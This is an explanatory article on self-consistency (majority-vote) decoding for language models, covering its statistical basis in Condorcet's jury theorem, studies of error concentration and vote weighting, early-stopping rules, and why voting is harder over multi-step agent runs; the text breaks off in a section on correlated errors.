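# Self-consistency for language-model agents: when majority voting makes sequences of actions more reliable

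## What self-consistency decoding is

Self-consistency is a method for getting more reliable answers from a language model. A program sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness in each reply, and keeps the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for questions with a single short answer, such as arithmetic word problems. It needs no further training or second model, but it uses more computation, since twenty replies require about twenty times the output of one.

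Language models now act as agents that process refunds, change bookings and send emails. The same agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Voting reduced this kind of variation in arithmetic, so it might make agents more consistent too.

### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One token is picked and added to the text, and the process repeats. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method.

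Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input yields the same output every time. Beam search carries forward a fixed number of the most probable partial texts instead of one, and it too is deterministic. Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. How random the draw is depends on a setting, the temperature. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the probability of token $i$, whose score is $u_i$, at temperature $T$ as

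$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

If two tokens' scores differ by one, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A high temperature gives more varied text but may lower the average quality of the outputs. Many systems therefore sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k sampling), which keeps very unlikely tokens out of the text.

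Self-consistency also relies on chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. The prompt contains a few worked examples that explain the solution in full sentences before giving the answer, and the model then writes out its own reasoning in the same way. For example, if a car park has three cars and two more arrive, the model writes that 3 + 2 = 5 before it gives the answer. The written reasoning matters for voting because it gives the samples more ways to differ. When Wang and colleagues had one model reason in equations alone, which are much shorter than sentences, self-consistency raised its score on a set of maths problems from 5.0% to 6.5%. When the same model reasoned in sentences, self-consistency raised its score from 17.1% to 27.7%.

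### Sampling the reasoning and counting the answers

The method of Wang and colleagues has three stages. First, a chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to reason in writing before it answers. Second, the program draws $N$ independent samples from the same model on that prompt. Third, it extracts the final answer from each sample, discards the reasoning and counts how often each answer occurs. For arithmetic, it takes the first number after the words "The answer is".

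If $a_i$ is the final answer in sample $i$, the winner is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when sample $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. The winner of this "majority vote" may have less than half of the votes.

Wang and colleagues describe the vote as "marginalizing out" the reasoning. The term comes from probability theory. A model can reach the same answer along many lines of reasoning, each with its own probability, and the total probability of the answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the sum over every line of reasoning $r$ that ends in it:

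$$\Pr(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} \Pr(r, a \mid q)$$

There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to compute that sum directly. But sampling produces each one roughly in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples that end in $a$ estimates the total probability of $a$. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, choosing the most probable token at each step, and that line may end in an answer with a low total probability.

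A question from Wang and colleagues' paper shows the difference. Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. The first two rows below are based on samples from the same model, and the other three are illustrative.

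| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 |
| 2 | The second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45, and 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 5 |

The answer 25 wins with two votes out of five. Samples 1 and 2 reach it through different reasoning, but only the final answers are counted, so both vote for 25. The other three samples are wrong, but each gives a different answer. If samples 4 and 5 had repeated the mistake in sample 3, 40 would have won three to two. The method depends on samples not sharing the same mistake too often.

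Every sample gets an equal vote, although the model also supplies a probability for each output. Wang and colleagues tried weighting the votes by these probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with equal votes, 74.1% with votes weighted by probabilities adjusted for output length, and 59.9% with votes weighted by unadjusted probabilities. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for every sample, whether its solution was right or wrong, so weighting by them did not improve the score.

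### What the first experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested four models, one of them in two versions, on arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. The baseline was the same chain-of-thought prompt with one greedy output. On GSM8K the percentages of correct answers were:

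| Model | Greedy decoding | Self-consistency | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 | 23.4 | 8.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 17.9 |

Gains elsewhere were often smaller. Self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of a science exam benchmark. Voting over forty samples does not help when a model almost never finds the correct answer. UL2-20B scored 0.0% with both greedy decoding and self-consistency on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words.

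Comparisons with other methods that use the same amount of computation help explain why voting works. Sample-and-rank also draws many samples, but it keeps the one the model assigns the highest probability. On code-davinci-001, it improved accuracy far less than voting did with the same number of samples, as one would expect if those probabilities barely separate right solutions from wrong ones.

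Beam search did worse still. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, UL2-20B scored 23.6% with a beam of one (greedy decoding), 19.3% with a beam of five and 16.1% with a beam of ten. Self-consistency improved with more samples, from 19.7% for a single random sample to 24.9% for a vote over five and 25.3% for a vote over ten. A vote over the ten outputs of a beam search scored only 21.2%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those outputs being too similar for voting to help much.

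Adding samples kept helping up to 40, but by less and less. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with 5 or 10 to get most of the gain.

All of these models are long out of date, and the method has since lost much of its value on questions of this kind. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested a variant on two Gemini 2.5 models, using a further model call to choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time with one output and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, at about 20 times the cost. Loo ran Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so that gain amounts to one question. The study is too small to show much about harder problems, but it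 does show that voting can correct very little when a model is nearly always right the first time.

### From answers to actions

Unlike a single model call that answers a question, an agent works in a loop with an environment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent by this loop, in which it takes in observations, chooses an action in pursuit of a goal, acts, and adjusts to the result.

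*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks. In one common kind, a customer wants a refund for part of an order. The agent might look up the customer, open the order, check the refund policy, ask the customer to confirm the item, and issue the refund. Each of these is a step, in which the agent reads the situation, takes one action and sees the result. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a step as a thought, an action and an observation, which the agent repeats until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps. One complete attempt is a run, which some papers, including *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), call a trajectory. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, retail tasks take 4.4 actions on average and travel bookings take 8.8. At the end of a refund run, software checks that the shop's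 database contains the right refund and that no other customer's record has changed.

Because the model samples its tokens, two runs of the same task can diverge at any step, and one may end in the correct refund while the other ends in a wrong one. A benchmark's average success rate doesn't show this inconsistency, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter measure in *τ-bench*, pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of $k$ separate runs. Li and colleagues used it with 20 runs per task. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model they tested, completed 66.50% of tasks on an average run and 47.53% in all 20 runs. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%.

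If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of tasks in all 20 runs. So it must handle nearly half the tasks dependably and do much worse than its average on many of the rest. A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 runs and 10.93% every time. It therefore succeeded on 78% of tasks in some runs but not others. Voting can help on these tasks, at least where the right outcome is more common than any particular wrong one.

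An agent that completes a task only some of the time is a practical problem for whoever deploys it, because a customer's refund request normally gets one run, and nobody picks the best of 20 afterwards. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated offices for a working day. The best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, 68.2% on a single run and 50.0% in all three runs. In one task the agent, acting as a television programming director, had to reschedule a show and get the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It did this in one run out of three. In the other two it sent the offer too early, and a later correction could not undo an email that the advertiser had already read.

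Unpredictable failure is also worse than the same amount of predictable failure. If an agent always fails at a certain kind of refund, its owner can send those requests to a person. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent completes a task in a share $p$ of its runs, its outcome consistency is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that their overall reliability score, which includes consistency, improved only slightly while accuracy rose.

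Majority voting worked for arithmetic, but it is harder to apply to a series of actions. Wang and colleagues limited their method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, and thought it could extend further given a good way to tell whether two outputs agree. An arithmetic sample can run to its end, and nothing is lost if its answer is outvoted. An agent's action takes effect immediately, and the next step starts from the result. A vote must therefore either come before each action or compare complete runs in separate copies of the environment. Both require deciding which actions or results count as the same.

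## When the most common answer is the right one

A vote returns the option the model samples most often, so it improves on a single sample only when that option tends to be the right one. Mathematicians studying juries and elections worked out the conditions for this long before language models. The conditions are easiest to see with single answers, without the complications of actions.

### Two options

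In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked how often a jury reaches the correct verdict by majority vote. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each juror is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the number of jurors $N$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ jurors are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. With three jurors, the sum is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Subtracting $p$, the accuracy of a single juror, leaves a gain of $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. Three jurors are therefore more accurate than one if $p$ is above one half and less accurate if it is below.

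Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger juries. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if $p$ is above one half and falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half.

Replacing the jurors with samples gives the simplest case of self-consistency. How quickly accuracy improves with more votes depends on how far $p$ is from one half. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that a majority of 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 75.3% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 97.9% of the time. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the figures are only 52.7% for 11 voters and 73.7% for 1,001.

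### More than two options

Most questions put to a language model have many possible answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to this case, where the option with the most votes wins. They proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any other single option, the right option is the most likely winner, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The right option can therefore win even when each voter is usually wrong, provided the errors are spread over several options.

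The table gives the probability that the right option wins outright, from List and Goodin's calculations. A tie counts as a loss.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | 11 voters | 51 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20 | 66.4% | 93.7% | about 100% |
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 51.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% |
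| 0.35 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 50.6% | 88.3% | about 100% |

In groups of 51, voters who are each right 35% of the time do better than voters who are each right 40% of the time, because the right answer leads the most popular wrong answer by 15 percentage points in the 35% group, compared with 5 or 10 points in the 40% groups.

The effect is large even with five samples. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question. If its wrong answers never coincide, the right answer needs only two votes to win. The probability of getting at least two is

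$$1 - 0.6^5 - 5(0.4)(0.6^4) = 0.66$$

If every wrong sample gives the same wrong answer, the right answer needs three votes, and the probability is

$$10(0.4^3)(0.6^2) + 5(0.4^4)(0.6) + 0.4^5 = 0.32$$

The vote therefore adds 26 points to the accuracy of a single sample in one case and takes away 8 in the other, although the model is right equally often in both. With 15 samples the probabilities move further apart, to 0.99 and 0.21. (The 0.66 counts a five-way tie as a loss. Picking at random among tied answers would raise it to 0.71.)

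### What the vote converges on

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, treat the vote as an estimate of the model's distribution of answers. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) shows the limit of voting using a public collection of 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the MATH benchmark. At least one of 16 samples was right on 80.0% of problems, and at least one of 1,024 was right on 95.2%. The accuracy of the vote stayed near 60% throughout, because on about 40% of problems some wrong answer was more common than the right one.

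Condorcet's theorem also assumes that voters err independently. Separate samples meet this assumption for a single question, since no draw affects another, but not across questions, because every sample comes from the same weights and prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the human equivalent, in which jurors who never speak to each other still make the same mistake because they heard the same misleading witness.

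A less optimistic version of the theorem allows for such shared causes. In this version, with two options, the accuracy of a very large majority vote approaches the share of cases in which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to be either. For example, two models might each be right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If the first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a large vote raises its accuracy to nearly 100%. If the second has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, a large vote lowers its accuracy to about 50%. A model's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether voting will help.

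The temperature affects both which answer is most probable and how many samples it takes to find it. When Li, Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature, single samples became less accurate, but votes over very many samples became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1.0. With fewer samples, a lower temperature worked better because it makes the leading answer stand out more from the rest. They also adjusted the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the two leading answers were close and raising it when they were far apart. With 40 samples per problem, averaged over ten starting temperatures, this raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH from 36.5% to 38.7%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 0.3 points on GSM8K, where it was already above 91%.

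Their adjustment depends on a test of whether the leading answer is really the model's favourite. They calculate that a margin of $1.16/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.37 with 10 samples and 0.18 with 40, leaves about a 5% chance that it is not. This calculation treats the two leading answers' shares as independent, but a vote for one cannot go to the other. Allowing for this raises the threshold to as much as $1.64/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.52 with 10 samples and 0.26 with 40. Votes with few samples therefore often leave it uncertain which answer the model favours, a separate question from whether that answer is right.

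### When wrong answers coincide

The example with five samples shows that voting depends on how often a model's wrong answers agree. The tendency of wrong samples to agree on the same wrong output is error concentration. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures it with a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples picked at random for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

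$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the question about Henry's cycling trip, the three wrong samples gave 40, 45 and 5. No two agree, so the index is 0. If two had given 40 and one 45, the index would be 1/3, and if all three had given 40, it would be 1.

Althoubi used the index to study reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Reasoning models and ordinary ones usually also differ in size and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off using the same weights. The study compared the two settings for models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain competition maths problems with open-ended answers, while GPQA Diamond and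 MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with four and ten options respectively. Each model answered every problem eight times in each setting. The study collected 74,944 samples in total, half from Qwen3 and half from two models each in the Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 families.

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on, with a median rise of 0.133 in the index. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, along with the share of problems on which three or fewer of the eight samples were right. Althoubi calls these problems the "danger zone" because a vote on them could produce a wrong answer.

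| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Problems at risk, reasoning off | Problems at risk, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model produced 522 different answers on MATH-500 without reasoning and 339 with it. On GPQA Diamond, it chose among the same four options either way, so a smaller set of possible answers cannot explain the rise there.

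The index needs at least two wrong samples per problem, and a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so its index then covers fewer and harder problems. On MATH-500 the smaller model had 117 such problems without reasoning and 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that had at least two wrong samples in both settings. The index still rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The margins of error are wide, and four of the ten original comparisons, taken individually, could be due to chance. The evidence is the consistent direction of the change, and it comes mainly from two sets of weights in one family. The other models show the same pattern on MATH-500, where all four reasoning models had a higher index than all four models that answered without reasoning.

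### Why reasoning did not make voting worse overall

On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about the same share of errors from the four models with reasoning (25.0%) as from the four without it (24.9%). If reasoning makes wrong answers agree, this share should be smaller for the reasoning models. Voting added fewer points of accuracy on average for the reasoning models (1.1, compared with 3.5 for the others), but they were already right on about 95% to 96% of single samples and had fewer errors to remove.

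The two effects of reasoning apply to different problems. When most samples are right, voting corrects the occasional wrong one, and it matters little whether the wrong samples agree. Across all the comparisons, voting gave a wrong answer to such a problem in at most 0.2% of cases. Error concentration matters when most samples are wrong and a few are right. On those problems, voting recovered the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. No reasoning model had more than 107 such problems out of 1,171, so the lower recovery rate would mean at most about five fewer right answers.

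Reasoning also shrinks the set of problems at risk, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6% across the ten comparisons. The harm from concentration therefore falls on fewer problems, and the two effects roughly cancel, though not exactly on every benchmark. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, voting removed 16.3% of the remaining errors for reasoning models and 9.1% for the others.

Li and Li tested the effect of agreement among errors more directly by changing which wrong answers a model gives while keeping its accuracy the same. In a calculated example, a model is right 30% of the time, wrong 60% of the time, and gives no answer 10% of the time. A vote over 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time if all the errors are the same wrong answer, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers.

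They then tried to spread out the errors of a real model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a task of sorting 16 words. Shuffling the words before each sample left the accuracy of single samples almost unchanged but raised the accuracy of a 16-sample vote from 57.4% to 78.5%. On 768 new MMLU-Pro questions, the method added only 0.26 points, well within the margin of error. Shuffling may help more when the order of the input causes the shared mistakes.

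Li and Li also found that the collision index can rise while voting improves. On the word-sorting task, they used a simple program to discard any sample that did not contain exactly the original 16 words. This raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2% on new inputs, but the remaining wrong answers agreed with each other more often than before. This can happen because the index measures only how often wrong answers agree, regardless of how many there are.

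### Why weighting the votes did not help

Two studies found little benefit from giving more weight to samples that look more reliable. Wang and colleagues weighted votes by the model's own probabilities. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain voting, for eight models on five benchmarks, using signals such as the length of the output, the number of hedging words and the probability the model gave to its answer. None of the 280 combinations improved significantly on plain voting after a correction for the number of tests. Five looked significant before the correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

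One reason is that the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, too small an advantage on too few problems to matter. On MATH-500, the average gain from weighting was 0.15 points.

The probabilities are also a poor guide to which of several conflicting samples is right. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, examined the probabilities Qwen2.5-7B assigns when it writes its chosen option on GPQA Diamond. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically rated its choice at least 780 million times as likely as the next option. Across different problems, right samples were somewhat more likely than wrong ones to show high confidence. But a weighted vote compares samples for the same problem, and Bahuguna detected no difference there.

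Bahuguna's interpretation is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the final probability reflects how firmly the reasoning points to an answer, not whether the reasoning is sound. Althoubi's results fit this interpretation. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the answer suggested that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on. Althoubi tested weighted votes but not methods that discard doubtful samples before voting, so confidence may still help there.

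### How voting can hurt most problems and still raise the average

Bahuguna also compared, for each problem, the chance that a single sample is right with the chance that a 64-sample vote is right. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 problems in GPQA Diamond, with at least 64 samples per problem.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
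| Average accuracy, 64-sample vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Problems on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one problem | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one problem | 66 points | 70 points |

Both results can be true because voting pushes accuracy on each problem towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of six problems, where it gives some wrong answer more often, and a 55% chance of solving each of four others. A very large vote gets the six wrong and the four right, which raises average accuracy from 34% to 40%. Voting lowers accuracy on most of the problems, but the average rises because the model gains 45 points on each of the four and loses only 20 on each of the six.

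In Bahuguna's data this happens almost exactly, because a 64-sample vote uses nearly all the samples collected for a problem. The vote is right only if the right answer leads among them. For Qwen, the right answer led on about 73 problems and appeared at least once without leading on another 112, which are the 56.6%. Any problem that a model occasionally gets right but more often gets wrong in the same way counts as harmed, even if its chance of a right answer only falls from 2% to 0%. The percentage therefore mostly reflects how hard the benchmark was for these models. Llama's average accuracy on a single sample was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Althoubi's results on the same benchmark suggest that the problem shrinks in stronger models but does not disappear. With reasoning on, 33.9% of the problems were at risk for the smaller Qwen3 model and 27.3% for the larger one.

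Knowing in advance which problems to vote on would help. Choosing the best number of samples for each problem with knowledge of the answers would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, although Bahuguna estimates that a few points of this come from choosing and scoring with the same samples. Bahuguna also tried choosing the number without the answers, by drawing eight samples, accepting their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This gave 36.8%, almost the same as always voting over 64.

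The method fails because agreement is a weak guide to correctness on these problems. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer was right on 52.5% of problems. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its samples were more divided, though that figure is based on only 35 problems. Althoubi's suggestion that reasoning concentrates errors cannot be the whole explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models is a reasoning model.

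Stronger models make the same kind of error less often. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. For 60% of their errors, agreement across reworded versions of the question was at least 80%. Agreement can therefore be falsely reassuring even when a model is usually right, which matters for agents that abstain when their samples disagree.

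### Why gains level off

Extra samples show which answer the model favours, so each one adds less once the leader is clear. They also help less as models improve, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

In Loo's test of newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, of which 1.2 came from the first three outputs and only 0.4 from increasing the number to 15. The smaller Flash-Lite model improved up to about 10 outputs, then levelled off and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo argues that the extra outputs introduced errors on problems the model could already solve. With a plain vote count, however, adding samples should make errors less likely on problems where most samples are right. Loo used a model instead of a vote count to choose the answer. That model may have chosen badly among many outputs, or the fall may be chance in such a small test.

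In Althoubi's study, taking eight samples instead of one raised the larger Qwen3 model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 95.8% to 97.0% with reasoning on. Reasoning was a better use of computation than extra samples. The smaller model reached 94.8% with reasoning on and a single sample, using about 5,250 tokens per problem, compared with 89.4% with reasoning off and eight samples, using about 9,600 tokens.

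Voting still helped reasoning models on problems they found difficult. On AIME, the four reasoning models gained an average of 9.2 points from voting over eight samples, compared with 4.7 points for the other models. On GPQA Diamond, the gains were 5.3 and 3.5 points. The benefit depends on how many questions a model often, but not always, answers correctly, and harder tests still include such questions for newer models.

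### Stopping when the result is settled

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on easy questions, where the first few already agree. Adaptive-consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, stops sampling once the answers have converged. According to Loo, it used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than fixed voting and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%. Because such stopping rules are statistical, they occasionally stop when more samples would have changed the majority answer.

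Li and Li describe a stopping rule that never changes the result of the fixed vote. Sampling stops when the leader cannot lose even if every remaining sample goes to the same rival. Suppose a program plans 16 samples, and after 11 the leader has nine votes and its only rival has two. The rival can reach at most seven votes with the five remaining samples, so the vote is settled. If $r$ samples remain, the leader must be at least $r$ votes ahead of every rival, or $r+1$ ahead of a rival that would win a tie. If the answers are not limited to a fixed set, the leader must also have more than $r$ votes, because a new answer could appear and receive all the remaining votes. Li and Li call this condition a certificate that the decision is locked.

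The rule works without knowing the right answer and makes no assumption about how the remaining samples will behave. It can never save more than half of the samples. After $n$ samples the leader is at most $n$ votes ahead, and it needs a lead at least as large as the number still to come. For large budgets, the saving depends on the margin $m$ between the model's two most probable answers. After $n$ samples the leader is about $mn$ votes ahead, so the vote is settled when $mn$ is about equal to the $B - n$ samples left from a budget of $B$. This gives

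$$n \approx \frac{B}{1+m}$$

A margin of 0.5 saves about a third of the samples, and a margin of 0.1 saves about 9%.

With a budget of 16 samples, the rule saved 28.35% of the samples on MMLU-Pro and 30.26% on a set of grade-school maths problems, without changing any answers, including the wrong ones. Bahuguna's method, which accepts an answer early when eight samples agree, used 63% of the 64 samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.14 points. Other rules have no fixed budget and stop when one answer is a set number of votes ahead, which suits very small steps.

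Early stopping works only if samples arrive one at a time or in small batches. In Li and Li's tests, it cut the total time for sequential requests by 26.2% to 36.6%. Sending all 16 requests at once was even faster but used every sample.

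## Why sequences of actions are harder to vote on than single answers

An agent's run differs from a single answer in five ways that matter for voting. Errors compound from step to step. Each action changes what the agent sees next. Several actions may be equally good. An action's effects can outlast the run. Every extra step increases the compute needed to take several samples.

### How small errors compound

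Suppose a refund agent needs 20 steps, chooses the right action 95% of the time at each one, and fails if any action is wrong. If its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

To succeed in 90% of runs, it would have to be right about 99.5% of the time at every step.

Now suppose a program samples five actions at each step and executes the one with the most votes. With two options, one right and one wrong, the vote fails only if at least three samples are wrong. The probability of that is

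$$10(0.05^3)(0.95^2) + 5(0.05^4)(0.95) + 0.05^5 = 0.0012$$

The agent then gets through all 20 steps with probability $0.9988^{20} = 0.98$. Voting raises the accuracy of each step by less than five percentage points but raises the success rate of the run by 62.

This result depends on the five samples making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that two of the five points of error come from steps where every sample makes the same mistake, perhaps because they all misread the refund policy in the same way. No vote can correct those steps. On the remaining steps the samples still err independently, and the vote is right 99.97% of the time. The agent now succeeds with probability

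$$(0.98 \times 0.9997)^{20} = 0.66$$

Taking more samples hardly helps, because even a perfect vote on the remaining steps gives only $0.98^{20} = 0.67$. The gap widens with the length of the task:

| Steps | One sample per step | Five votes, independent errors | Five votes, two points of shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
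| 100 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

### How one mistake leads to another

The example also treats the steps as independent. In a real run, the result of each action becomes part of the input to the next, so one mistake can mislead the agent for the rest of the task.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often one wrong step follows another, using 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, operated a computer through its terminal or analysed biological data. Every step in the software and computer tasks was labelled right or wrong. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this increase must come from hard tasks, where errors are more likely at every step.

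After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% on software tasks, where a failing test can expose the mistake, and 19% on computer tasks. In about 43% of the failed runs, things went wrong gradually rather than at one turning point.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four synthetic tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success fell with length roughly as the compounding formula predicts. Within long runs, though, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents seldom recovered from it.

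In one task, an agent had to follow a chain of links, each hidden until the agent had inspected the one before. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of an 8-link chain 87% of the time. If its error rate per link had stayed constant, it would have reached the end of a 16-link chain 76% of the time, but it did so only 13% of the time. The decline may be a different size for current agents on ordinary work, because these models date from 2024 and 2025 and some of the tasks carry errors forward by design. For example, one wrong edit to a string spoils every later version of it.

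An agent can undo a mistake and still fail the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent must, for example, find an object and put it somewhere. A step counted as wrong if it took the agent further from the goal, based on the number of remaining steps calculated by the simulator's planner. In about six in ten of the runs with a wrong step, the agent later got back to where it had been. Yet only 10.0% of one model's runs with a wrong step succeeded, and 7.8% of the other's. The agents had a limit of 50 steps and used too many of them undoing mistakes.

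Voting is therefore most useful before the first mistake. Suppose each step has two options and five samples err independently at the rates Rahman and colleagues found in computer tasks. After a right step, a vote cuts the chance of a wrong action from 5.3% to about 0.1%. After a wrong step, a vote raises it from 58.1% to about 65%. In software tasks, where the error rate after a wrong step is 40.4%, a vote still helps, but only reduces the rate to about 32%. Real samples would probably do worse, because they all share the same misleading history.

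### Whether linked errors lower or raise success

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how correlated errors affect an agent's chance of success. Khanal, Tao and Zhou argue in *Beyond pass@1* that an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, so success falls faster as the sequence of actions gets longer than it would if errors were independent. Lin and colleagues show that positive correlation between errors can raise the chance of success.

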